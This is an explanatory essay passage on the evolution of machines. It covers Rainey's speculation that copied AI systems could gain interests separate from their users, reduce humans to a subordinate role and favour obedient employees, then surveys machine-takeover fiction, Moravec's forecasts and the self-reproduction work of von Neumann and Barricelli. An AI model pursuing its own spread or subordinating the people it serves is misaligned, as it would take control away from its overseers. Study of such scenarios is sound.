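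The third route would change the result of the test. If an AI system could be copied only from parent to child, a version that left its users with fewer children would tend to die out with their families. For the same reason, biologists expect parasites that spread only from parent to child to become less harmful. But companies now distribute AI to millions of unrelated users at once, so its spread doesn't depend on how many children those users have. In an earlier draft of the article, Rainey wrote that language has no evolutionary interests apart from ours and lasts only because we do. But depending on us to last doesn't guarantee that language has no separate interests, since a tapeworm also lasts only because its hosts do.

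Even a complete merger might leave humans in a minor role. Of the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, because selection on the merged whole does not depend on which part came first. He adds that such a change would be hard to recognise, since the new part would first appear as a subordinate tool. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what would make such a composite a single mind as well as a single evolutionary unit.

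Rainey's most practical example is a business. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place, hire new people and get a firm much like the old one. Competition would then favour the firms whose copies resembled them most reliably. Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Butler's argument about competition lacked a means of inheritance, which the copied AI system provides. The trait favoured here is human obedience at work. It would spread through hiring and training, so people could become more obedient employees without any change in what their children inherit.

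## Fiction and forecasts of machines that outgrow their designers

In the twentieth century Butler's subject was taken up mostly by fiction writers. A story can't show that machines will evolve, but its writer has to decide how the machines multiply, why they differ and why some succeed, so Lewontin's conditions can be applied to stories as well as to real machines. Most of the well-known stories don't depend on natural selection, because their machines take over by multiplying, by rebelling, or by looking after people so well that the people become helpless.

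### Helplessness and revolt

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in single rooms, and one worldwide Machine feeds them, treats their illnesses and plays them music. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine. When the apparatus breaks down, nobody knows how to fix it, and the civilisation dies. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and the danger in his story is again dependence on machines. Taylor (2023) points out in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* that the Machine repairs itself and even acquires new functions, but that Forster doesn't explore machines that reproduce. The story has only one Machine, so selection between machines can't occur.

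In Forster's story, selection acts on the people, not the Machine. The authorities examine each baby at birth and kill any that look likely to grow strong, because a strong person would be miserable in a small room. This would make later generations feebler. Eliot's narrator had expected disuse to have that effect, but children do not inherit the effects of disuse.

In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), the Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy sends Swift's Gulliver to a planet of musical machines that reproduce by building new ones in a factory. Six or seven machines work on each new one, examining every part so thoroughly that the finished machine has no faults. Gulliver considers this more reliable than human reproduction. It also rules out natural selection, because perfect copying leaves no variation to select from.

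Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" into English. Its robots are made of an artificial living substance and do most of the work in the factory that produces them, under a few human managers. They can't breed, and they can't make more robots without the founder's secret formula. When a scientist gives some of them feelings such as pain and irritability, they come to despise their masters and rise up. The revolt results from this change in design rather than from natural selection, since no type of robot wins by leaving more copies than another.

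But Taylor and Dorin's survey of such works, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, finds that only Čapek engages much with the idea that people might control the machines' reproduction. In his play, the besieged managers plan to bargain with the formula for making robots, then discover that it no longer exists. The robots have won the war but face extinction, because the only copy of their hereditary information was a document in a human safe. The play also exposes a weakness in this kind of control, since refusing to make new robots ends the lineage only when the existing ones wear out, and those are enough to kill everyone in the factory but one.

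### Successors by design

In "The Last Evolution" (1932), John W. Campbell, later an influential editor of American science fiction, imagined machines that improve on themselves. Humans and intelligent machines live together on good terms until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a more intelligent machine to stop the attack, that machine leads to a better one, and the last of the series drives the invaders off. Humans die out before this victory, but the last two console themselves that evolution will continue through the machines, which can advance overnight as far as living things do in thousands of years.

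"Evolution" here means a succession of machines, each better than the last by design, so the story needs no competing population or accidental variation. The machines improve quickly because Campbell assumes that a designer can reliably make something cleverer than itself, which is the hard part. The British writer S. Fowler Wright had already described self-designing machines in "Automata" (1929). Taylor and Dorin see such stories as forerunners of the technological singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves at an ever faster rate until people can no longer follow.

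Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) comes closer to describing selection. During a long war between East and West, Western engineers build killing machines that can repair and manufacture themselves, and that become too dangerous for people to go near. The automatic factories then start designing machines that look human, such as a small boy with a teddy bear, so that soldiers will let them into a bunker. Dick doesn't say whether the types that kill more soldiers get built in larger numbers, so the new types may be the result of good design rather than selection. In the last lines, the hero realises that one variety has made a bomb to use against the others. Selection would take place, even if nobody planned it, if rival varieties destroyed each other and the survivors went on building their own kind.

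In Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories keep supplying goods after a war and use up materials the survivors need. The survivors get two factories to fight by leaving out a pile of scarce tungsten that both need. At the end, a factory is making seeds that grow into new factories, and it may be sending some into space. Dick doesn't give the seeds any inherited differences, so he describes growth rather than evolution.

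### Bernal's globes

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal meant *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) as a serious prediction. He expected people to replace more and more of the body with artificial parts, and he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". This is Butler's idea of machines as limbs, extended until most of the body is artificial. Bernal also thought that humanity might split in two, with one branch remaking itself in this way and the other living more simply.

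He expected the first branch to move into space, in hollow globes about ten miles across that would each house twenty or thirty thousand people. Each globe would run on sunlight, collect meteoric matter for raw material and recycle all its waste. Eventually it would build another globe beside itself, much as a single-celled animal divides. In a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote, Bernal predicts that the globes would come to differ, partly through "the tendencies of their colonists". They would compete for sunlight and the matter they needed to grow, until the pressure drove some adventurous colony out of the solar system.

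This meets Lewontin's conditions if new globes resemble old ones, which is likely when the old globe builds the new one and supplies its first inhabitants. The globe and its people reproduce together, as in the composite individual that Rainey and Hochberg later proposed, so selection could change the people along with the machinery. A colony that preferred to stay small would found few others, so its preference would become rarer. Bernal did not want artificial life to have the same freedom. He thought people would use it to help with their own work and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

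### A selection experiment on an island

In Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), a military engineer named Cookling deliberately starts natural selection among machines. Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press (2018), and he describes the machines in enough detail for a reader to check them. Cookling and his assistant Bud, who narrates the story, land on a desert island less than two miles across. They spend three days laying out heaps of iron, copper and zinc, then put down one small metal crab. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory.

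Dneprov's crab runs on sunlight, and its only function is to build more crabs. It cuts metal with an electric arc, makes the parts in its mouth, turns sand into silicon for its solar cells and assembles the copy on a platform under its belly. By the second evening there are eight crabs, and Cookling expects the number to multiply by eight every day. He wants to release crabs in enemy territory, where they would eat every tank, gun and aircraft. He predicts more than ten million crabs in ten days, which would take 30,000 tonnes of metal at three kilograms each, but multiplying by eight every day would produce over a billion.

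Growth alone would not improve the crabs, so Cookling relies on copying errors. He explains that a factory can't make even two identical bearing balls. Each crab checks its offspring against its own body, not the original, so errors accumulate over generations. Bud objects that a badly copied crab may be unable to reproduce. Cookling replies that better crabs will then use it as raw material. He refuses to design a better crab himself because he expects one to evolve on the island.

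Cookling doesn't mention that crabs using their own bodies as the pattern would presumably pass on wear and damage, such as a bent claw, along with the lucky accidents. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids this problem by copying a separate description of itself.

When the loose metal runs out, Cookling throws the crabs some cobalt, which switches off their built-in restraint towards each other, and they start cutting up other crabs for metal. The first successful new crabs are small and fast, with a large mirror to collect sunlight, and they attack several opponents at once. Because they have no battery, they stop at sunset. Slow giants nearly half as tall as a man then eat them and build even larger offspring. This displeases Cookling, because slow giants are useless for sabotage.

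Cookling's mistake was to assume that the island would select for what he wanted. He wanted crabs that could spread quickly through a country full of metal, but the only metal left on the island was in other crabs. That favoured crabs that could overpower their neighbours and keep working after dark. In a country full of tanks, a crab that used its metal to grow large might well have left fewer descendants than one that copied itself at once. A breeder would have chosen the quick crabs each evening and scrapped the rest, but Cookling left selection to the environment. Near the end, Bud decides that someone could have steered the crabs' evolution towards useful work, such as extracting metal.

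The evolution is fast but not absurd. The crabs multiply by eight every day, which takes three doublings, so the twenty days before the ship returns allow about sixty generations. That is very few for new organs to arise by accident, but Dneprov's story mostly doesn't need them. The crabs change in size, and one type loses its battery. Another has an electrified body that gives Bud a shock when he hits it with a crowbar. Bud takes this for an evolved defence, though it could have begun as bad insulation. It is harder to believe that the crabs keep working at all, since most random changes to a complicated machine break it.

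In the end the crabs kill Cookling because he has metal teeth. The attack resembles the revolt in *R.U.R.*, and Bud briefly wonders whether the crabs have evolved a hatred of people, but they ignore him. He realises that Cookling has metal teeth only when a crab taller than a man lifts the engineer to its mouth. Cookling had designed the crabs' appetite for metal, and evolution only made them bigger and stronger.

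### Lem's flies

In *The Invincible* (1964), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, machines evolve to become small and simple. A heavily armed starship, the *Invincible*, lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship. The crew find the other ship intact and its people dead, some from hunger despite plenty of food on board. Something had erased their memories so thoroughly that they behaved like infants.

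The expedition's biologist, Lauda, proposes that a ship from another civilisation came down on the planet millions of years ago, and that its machines outlived their makers. In his account, the machines could repair themselves and build others, and they competed with the local animals and with one another. Two kinds lasted longest. One stayed in place and formed metal structures that the explorers at first take for a ruined city. The other, which won, became tiny and mobile and ran on sunlight. One of these metal "flies" can do almost nothing by itself, but when disturbed they gather into a cloud whose magnetic field can wipe the memory of a brain or a computer.

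On this theory, the most intelligent machines lost because a large machine with a sophisticated brain needs more energy and more kinds of material, both to run and to be copied, and a single hit can disable it. A fly needs very little, and losing a thousand flies barely weakens a cloud. Intelligence also makes a machine vulnerable to the cloud's weapon, which harms only things that have a memory to lose. The crew learn this when they send out their most powerful vehicle, the Cyclops. It holds its own until the cloud scrambles its computer, and then the crew have to destroy it because it has become a danger to them.

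Lem was right that natural selection need not favour intelligence, since bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains. But selection can favour it, as it did on Earth in animals for which brains were worth the energy. One could also object that the flies on Regis III have not lost their intelligence, since a cloud of them fights skilfully. If so, the intelligence belongs to the swarm and lasts only while the swarm stays together.

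The flies defeat the explorers with a weapon that evolved against other machines but also happens to work on human brains. The cloud neither hates people nor wants to conquer them, and the ship's navigator, Rohan, comes to think that humans should leave the planet alone. Lem later applied the same reasoning to war in "The Upside-Down Evolution" (1986), an essay written as a history from the future. In it, armies replace soldiers with swarms of artificial insects, because most of what a soldier does takes little intelligence.

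### Hogan's damaged factory

James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) has a similar beginning but the opposite result. Hogan drew on a NASA study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon. In the novel's prologue, radiation from an exploding star damages an automatic alien ship sent to build factories on lifeless worlds. The ship lands on Saturn's moon Titan and starts work with garbled instructions. Its factories produce faulty robots, and the instructions for building robots end up scattered among them. Some new robots can then be built only by combining instructions from two others, which amounts to sexual reproduction.

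Over about a million years this produces an ecology of wild machines, some of which live off others. It also produces intelligent robots with kingdoms, heretics and a religion that worships the Lifemaker. The prologue is one of the most careful accounts of machine evolution in fiction, because Hogan explains where variation comes from and how machines inherit it. Mixing the instructions of two parents can also bring two improvements together in one descendant, which the harbour's careless carpenter could do only by luck.

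Hogan's account of how the robots evolved is more convincing than the robots themselves. He needed characters whom human visitors could talk to, and his robots resemble medieval Europeans far more closely than selection on a frozen moon would explain. Lem's flies are more believable because he did not need them to talk to humans.

### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put dates on the rise of the machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its work fairly well. It picks out edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 calculations for each point, so a computer that did the retina's job would have to perform

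1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion calculations per second.

Moravec then scaled this up to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina but about 100,000 times its volume. He chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion calculations per second, about 1,000 times the speed of the best supercomputers of the day. If computers went on improving as they had, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030.

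The estimate is rough. It would have been 1 trillion using the ratio of cells and 100 trillion using the ratio of volumes. But if the price of computing falls from $10 million to $1,000 in about twenty years, it halves every eighteen months, and at that rate a tenfold error moves the dates by only five years. A more serious problem is that a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Moravec expected the program to develop as robots acquired one ability after another, roughly as animals had, but his arithmetic doesn't show that it would.

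Moravec went on to predict that machines would take over from genes. People pass on culture as well as DNA, and culture has grown to make up most of what a modern person needs to know. So far it has depended on bodies that genes build. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves without help, he argued, culture can continue without those bodies, and machines will have outcompeted DNA. He thought a similar takeover might have happened before. The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, and that the organic molecules they used eventually displaced them.

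Selection plays little part in the first stage of this story. Computers became faster because engineers improved them and customers paid for the improvements, so the trend Moravec extrapolated is at most a form of breeding. Natural selection begins only after the takeover, when machines that copy themselves compete for energy and materials.

Moravec called the machines our children and thought we should be glad to see them carry on what we had begun. Natural selection is a problem for this hope, which is the most comforting part of his book. The machines would start with human culture, but they would tend to keep only the parts that helped them to multiply or took few resources to keep. The flies on Regis III, which also descend from the machines of a civilisation, have kept nothing of that civilisation.

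## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and Turing's alternative

Marshall's machines of 1867 built others like themselves, but he never explained how a machine could build something as complicated as itself. The mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) worked out an answer in 1948 and 1949. He lectured on it at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and began a more detailed version in 1952 but never finished it. After his death Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on early computers, completed the manuscript and published it with the lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

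In the last of the lectures, von Neumann described two ideas that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. To build a clock, a machine needs a complete description of the clock and the equipment to follow it, so it must contain more than the clock does. If machines can build only simpler machines, any line should soon die out. Yet animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the long run their descendants have become far more complicated. By "complication" he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, not how intricate it looks, and he admitted that the idea was vague.

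To make the problem definite, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds of part, including girders, artificial muscles, devices that weld or cut a joint, and switches that process signals. The machine picks up the parts it needs and joins them. The explanation depends on parts that are simpler than a whole organism, which would leave nothing to explain, but more complex than single atoms, which would bury the problem in chemical detail. Von Neumann conceded that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

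### A description used twice

Von Neumann's machine has three working parts and a description. The description is a chain of girders in which a side girder stands for 1 and no side girder stands for 0. A long enough chain can record the steps for building any machine from the available parts. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the description of a machine X.

Part A is a universal constructor. Given φ(X), the description of any machine X, it builds X, using up the description. Part B copies descriptions without following them, and would copy a meaningless chain just as well. Part C is a controller that switches on A and B in the right order, joins their products and releases them.

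None of the three can reproduce by itself. To make the combination reproduce, von Neumann attached a description of all three:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The controller, C, starts B, which turns the one description into three. A then uses up one of them to build a new A + B + C. C attaches one of the two remaining descriptions to the new machine, which it then releases, and the parent keeps the other. In the lecture, von Neumann had B turn the description into only two. A note by Burks in the book implies that the parent would then give away its last description and could not reproduce again.

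Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by having the description, φ(A + B + C), cover only the machine's three working parts and not itself. B copies the description without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy. If the description also had to be described, that second description would need a third, and so on without end. Figures from von Neumann's later version, in which machines occupy squares on a grid, show how quickly the descriptions would grow. A machine that fills a block of 100 by 100 squares occupies 10,000 of them, but its description takes at least 20,012. Describing those squares as well would take more than 40,000 others, which would need describing in turn. The definition is not circular either, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work with any X before choosing A + B + C as the X.

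Living cells also use their DNA in both ways. Some of their machinery reads genes to make proteins, while other machinery copies the DNA regardless of what it encodes. Rocha (2025) stresses in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that von Neumann proposed this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

A machine might do without a description by examining its own body and copying what it found, much as Dneprov's crabs did. Von Neumann first objected that this is harder, because a description is a chain that a copier can follow from one end to the other, whereas the parts of a machine connect in all directions. He later argued, more convincingly, that a copier has to prod a working machine to examine it and may change it by doing so, while a description stays as it is. He also suspected, but didn't prove, that having a machine describe itself completely would lead to logical paradoxes.

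### An extra part that can mutate

Von Neumann then added a part D, which could be any machine, such as a lathe, and extended the description to include it. The offspring now inherit D along with the equipment for reproduction. This let him show how machines could pass on a mutation, by which he meant a random change to any one element. The effect of a mutation depends on where it occurs.

| What changes | Usual result |
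|---|---|
| Part A, B or C itself | The machine can't reproduce properly |
| The description of A, B or C | The machine builds sterile offspring |
| Part D itself | This machine has an altered lathe, but its offspring have the old one |
| The description of D | The offspring and their descendants have the altered lathe |

A random change will therefore most likely end the line of descent, but some changes are harmless enough to pass on. Rocha emphasises that only changes to the description matter for evolution, because the offspring don't inherit changes to the body. This is Weismann's barrier again, but von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding a device that would rewrite the description in response to a machine's experiences, so that its offspring would inherit acquired traits.

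Mutations in the description of D satisfy two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and inheritance. Selection also requires that some kinds of D lead to more copies than others. A lathe that made spare parts for the constructor might speed up reproduction, while one that made ornaments would probably slow it down. Von Neumann did not work out such a case. He remarked only that machines spreading over a surface would come into conflict, that this might lead to natural selection, and that the conditions for it "deserve study".

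### The threshold of complication

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complicated, and the process can become "explosive". He suggested counting parts as the crudest measure of complication and guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

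Von Neumann's scheme shows that a machine can build another as complicated as itself, so complication need not decline. It doesn't establish how complicated a machine must be to do this, because a simpler design might also work. Von Neumann did not claim that his designs were the simplest possible.

Whether complication can increase is a harder question. If someone gives a plain A + B + C the description φ(A + B + C + D), it will build a machine with a lathe, although it has none itself. In that sense the offspring is more complicated than its parent. But von Neumann thought that the description of a machine is as complicated as the machine, so the extra complication was already in the description. In evolution, the longer description has to arise through mutations instead, and selection has to preserve the useful ones.

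Von Neumann listed evolution as the last of five questions about automata, after self-reproduction. He thought the question of evolution needed a clearer formulation, above all of what makes one machine more efficient than another. He showed how machines could inherit mutations but did not prove that a population of them would evolve greater complexity.

### A machine on a grid

Floating parts are awkward to treat mathematically because one has to keep track of their positions and movements. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam suggested using a cellular automaton instead. This is an endless grid of squares, or cells, each in one of a fixed number of states, and a machine on the grid is a pattern of these states. At each time step, every cell takes on a new state that depends only on its present state and those of its neighbours.

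Von Neumann used 29 cell states, which Burks (1969) explains in plain terms in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*. One is blank. Twenty belong to the machine's wiring, which carries, combines and delays pulses. The other eight are brief stages that a blank cell passes through as it turns into wiring. The machine builds by changing the states of cells, without moving any parts. It extends an arm into a blank area and sends pulses along it, and the right series of pulses turns the cell at the tip into the required kind of wiring. Other pulses can turn wiring back into blank cells.

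The machine and its description would fill about 200,000 cells, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history. That was far too many for the computers of the time, although in 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli was already running much simpler self-copying numbers on a computer at von Neumann's institute. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili got the first version of the full machine to work in 1994.

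Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) describes a design simplified by adding three states that let signals cross. The machine measures the tape that describes what it will build and copies it symbol by symbol. It then reads the original tape in groups of five symbols, which it treats as orders to move the arm, set the state of a cell or start the finished machine. In one example of 449,127 steps, copying the tape took about 140,000 and building the structure it described took about 127,000.

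Pesavento considers such machines poor models of living things, because they are rigidly deterministic and can't tolerate faults. Both weaknesses matter for evolution. A machine that never miscopies its tape produces no variation, so someone has to alter the tape by hand. If copying did sometimes go wrong, most copies of such a large machine could be faulty even at a low error rate. Suppose each of 200,000 cells had one chance in 100,000 of coming out wrong. The average copy would contain two errors, and only about 14% of copies would be perfect. If every error were fatal, a machine would have to make more than seven copies, on average, to produce one that worked.

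Rocha answers that only the grid versions are brittle, not the general scheme. Cells follow the scheme and survive many errors, partly because the genetic code has 64 "words" for only 20 building blocks, so some errors make no difference. This is a good defence of the scheme as an account of cells, but an engineer would still have to design that redundancy into a machine.

### When is self-reproduction trivial?

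On a grid where any blank cell next to a black one turns black, a single black cell soon "reproduces" in every direction. Few people would be impressed, since the grid's rule makes the copies, not the cell. Von Neumann saw the same problem with crystals, which grow more of themselves, though nobody wants to call that reproduction. He proposed that real self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations.

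Later writers mostly looked for a different test. Burks described von Neumann's goal as a grid with one rule throughout, on which some machine can perform any computation and another can build any machine of a broad class. He added that each cell should have fairly few states. Otherwise one could make the mistake of choosing parts that are too large, putting a whole computer into every cell, and reproduction would not be hard. Edgar Codd, in his doctoral work, managed with eight states per cell.

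But in 1973 the computer scientist Gabor Herman showed that requiring a universal computer and constructor does not exclude trivial cases. He designed a system in which a machine meets that requirement and still reproduces trivially.

Requiring a universal constructor can also exclude too much, since no known animal or plant can build every possible machine. Christopher Langton, who later gave the field of artificial life its name, dropped this requirement in 1984. He instead required a pattern to use its information in both of von Neumann's ways, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. He designed a loop of only 86 cells, each with eight possible states. Signals run round the loop and out along an arm, where they act as instructions to lengthen the arm and turn corners. The loop also passes copies of the signals into the arm, and after 151 steps the arm has closed into a second loop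 with the same signals inside. Pesavento accepts that Langton's work shows self-reproduction does not require a universal constructor. But the loop's signals specify only a side and a corner, so there is no obvious way for a more complicated machine to evolve from it.

Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in "John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity" (2000) that participants in the dispute had missed von Neumann's real problem. He thought von Neumann wanted to know how machines could give rise to more complicated machines, and that self-reproduction was only part of the answer. A vast range of machines, from simple to very complicated, can share the same A, B and C and differ only in D. Mutations in the description connect these machines, so a lineage can move from one to another without needing a new way to reproduce. The physicist Freeman Dyson had made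 a similar point in 1979, in a passage quoted in *From Idea to Reality*. He wrote that evolution does not have to redesign the basic biochemical machinery, only modify and extend the genetic instructions.

The 1949 lecture supports McMullin, since it starts from the puzzle about complication and treats heritable mutation as part of self-reproduction. The 1952–53 manuscript supports him less, because nearly all of it concerns construction and copying, with only a few paragraphs on evolution. But even if a path exists between two machines, evolution may not take it. If most of the machines along the path work worse than the first, selection will tend to remove them before the lineage reaches anything better.

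### Energy, repair and the first machine

Von Neumann ignored fuel in his first design and planned to consider it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. On the grid, pulses require no energy. Real machines would need it, and a design that used less might leave more copies, as Marshall had seen when he made his machines search for fuel.

*From Idea to Reality* points out that the machine also can't maintain itself, so outside damage could easily stop it. Von Neumann knew that organisms deal with faults very differently from the computers of his day, which were designed to stop at the first error so that an engineer could find it. He suggested that organisms keep going because their parts are independent enough to reorganise themselves and take over in an emergency, which the parts of his self-reproducing machine can't do.

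He also did not explain where the first self-reproducing machine would come from. He called the existence of organisms "a miracle of the first magnitude", which is less of a miracle only because one organism can produce many. Leaving out the origin is a serious gap in an account of life, since nobody was there to assemble the first cell, though it is less serious for machines, because people could build the first one. But they would have to get A, B and C all working, and provide a supply of parts, before evolution could begin.

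### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing suggested a way to imitate evolution that doesn't require machines to reproduce. Von Neumann had modeled his universal constructor on Turing's theory of a universal computing machine, which can imitate any other. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing considered how to write a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate about sixty people would need fifty years to finish it, if they discarded none of their work.

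Turing thought it might be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easier to program. He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so he proposed that an experimenter teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to the hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

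This is artificial selection on a lineage of designs, since the experimenter both makes the machines and chooses among them. The education improves only one machine and is not part of the evolution. If the next child machine starts with blank sheets again, it inherits the structure but not what the previous machine learned.

Turing expected his method to be faster than evolution because he thought an intelligent experimenter could speed up the survival of the fittest, which he called "a slow method for measuring advantages". In nature, a small advantage may take many generations to show, whereas a teacher can give two machines the same lesson and compare the results. Turing also argued that the experimenter need not wait for a lucky mutation. If he can find the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will fix it.

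That last advantage depends on understanding why a machine fails. Yet later in the same paper Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. The experimenter then has to try changes and judge them by the machine's behaviour, as do the AI breeders whom Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe. Machines can still be tested much faster than by natural selection, but only for the qualities the experimenter thinks of testing.

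## Programs that reproduce and evolve inside computers

In January 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), a scientist of Italian and Norwegian parentage, arrived at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann worked. Barricelli used the institute's computer at night, when it was not running defence calculations. Von Neumann wanted to know how to build something that reproduces, whereas Barricelli gave numbers a rule for copying themselves and studied what they evolved into.

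Barricelli's world was a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a positive or negative whole number. At each step, or generation, the computer calculated a new ring from the old one. The historian George Dyson (1997) writes in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life* that each number took up eight bits of memory and that Barricelli chose the starting numbers by drawing cards from a shuffled deck.

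### Numbers that copy themselves

According to *From Idea to Reality*, Barricelli had tried the simplest rule by hand on graph paper before he had a computer. Under this rule, a number stays where it is and copies itself as many cells away as its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. For example, a 2 in cell 1 copies itself into cell 3.

Sometimes two numbers land in the same cell. *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (Barricelli, 1962) describes one version in which he added the two and subtracted whatever the cell had held before. Suppose cell 1 holds a 3 and cell 3 holds a 1. Both copy themselves into cell 4, which was empty, so the next generation has a 4 there. This 4 is a mutant, and one generation later it copies itself into cell 8.

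These numbers meet Lewontin's conditions because they differ, their copies resemble them, and some spread better than others. Barricelli agreed that this was Darwinian evolution, but it soon reached a limit. However many mutations occur, he wrote, the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

### Numbers that need help

Barricelli believed that the first genes had the same problem. He favoured symbiogenesis, a theory from the Russian botanists Konstantin Merezhkovsky and Boris Kozo-Polyansky, which holds that complex organisms arose when simpler ones joined together. A gene with only two forms can hardly evolve by itself, but a group of *n* such genes can have 2ⁿ varieties. With twenty genes, selection has more than a million varieties to act on.

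On the Princeton computer, he therefore made numbers depend on each other. Under the new rule, a number moves by its own value and leaves nothing behind. If a different number occupied the landing cell in the previous generation, the first number gets a second copy, and the other number's value determines how far from the starting point that copy goes. If the second copy also lands where a different number was, the rule applies again.

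If cell 4 holds a 2 and cell 6 holds a 3, the 2 moves to cell 6. Because that cell held a 3, a second 2 appears in cell 7, three cells from where the first 2 started. The 3 moves to cell 9, which was empty, so it is not copied.

| Generation | Cells holding a 2 | Cell holding a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 6, 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 15 |

Without the 3, there would only ever be one 2, moving round the ring. The 2 doesn't cause the 3 to be copied in turn, so the 3 doesn't multiply. A group can multiply as a whole only if its members cause one another to be copied. Barricelli found that random numbers often settled into such groups, which he called "symbioorganisms", within a few generations. One of them is 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. On a ring filled with repeats of this pattern, the rule reproduces it exactly in every generation, five cells further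 to the right.

### Parasites, repair and crossing

Some groups of numbers could reproduce only beside another kind. One of them, which Barricelli called a parasite, lost its numbers one by one when he ran it alone. Next to a simple pattern of 1 and −1, it multiplied normally and gradually destroyed its host. Parasites often ended a run by wiping out their hosts and then dying out themselves. Dyson describes how Barricelli held them back by changing the rule in some regions so that they could reproduce only once per generation.

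Groups could also repair each other. Barricelli randomly deleted many of the numbers in five neighbouring copies of one pattern. None of the five could have recovered alone, but together they restored the original in a few generations. When two different patterns met, they could exchange parts, as in sexual reproduction. Crossing (9, −11, 1, −7) with (5, −11, 1, −3) gave (5, −11, 1, −7), and swapping the parents' positions gave (9, −11, 1, −3). According to Dyson, most of the new varieties that spread came from such crossings rather than from mutations.

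But the evolution usually stopped within a few hundred generations, when one primitive variety filled the ring. Different numbers then no longer collided, so there were no more mutations. Barricelli got round this by using different mutation rules in different parts of the ring and by running several rings at once, swapping stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them every 200 or 500 generations. Some runs then went on evolving for thousands of generations. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's page *Nils A. Barricelli*, dominant species stayed the same for long periods and then suddenly gave way to new ones.

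The best evidence that selection had improved Barricelli's organisms comes from a contest in which he put organisms from generation 1,800 of a run on the same ring as their successors from generation 5,000. The later organisms took over the whole ring within 27 generations. This shows only that they were fitter under the rules that governed their evolution. Barricelli also admitted that he did not fully understand why his method worked, and that it would more likely fail than succeed with other combinations of rules.

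In 2026 Giulia Bianchi and Tim Taylor translated Barricelli's first report on the 1953 runs from Italian, as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*. The same year Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, a workshop group, described re-running his rules on modern computers in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. They also extended the rules to a two-dimensional grid, where scattered numbers again formed repeating patterns that spread. They note that Barricelli lacked the resources to test his claims rigorously, and they only outline how someone might measure self-repair.

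Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection need symbiosis to produce anything complex. His experiments support the weaker conclusion that a single number can't evolve far because it has no room for more information, and that joining numbers is one way to make room. In von Neumann's machines, a mutation could make room instead by lengthening the description that each machine carried.

### Playing for the right to reproduce

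By 1959 Barricelli wanted to know whether his organisms could evolve to do something besides reproduce. He moved to a faster computer in New York and replaced the mutation rule with a game. When numbers from two organisms were about to enter the same cell, the organisms played Tac Tix, in which players take turns removing counters from a square board. The winner got the cell. The program used a stretch of sixteen numbers in each organism as that organism's strategy.

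The results in 1960 were mixed. In several runs the share of organisms that played with any skill rose, and Barricelli reported a small improvement over 2,300 generations. *From Idea to Reality* notes that other runs did not show the same gains, and that in at least one, a parasite stopped its host from improving further. The parasite never learned to play well and relied on its host to win games for it.

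Barricelli was partly acting as a breeder because he chose the game, though the winners were decided by play. The game also limited what could evolve, because its rules never changed and an organism that played perfectly could not have improved any further.

### Life as it could be

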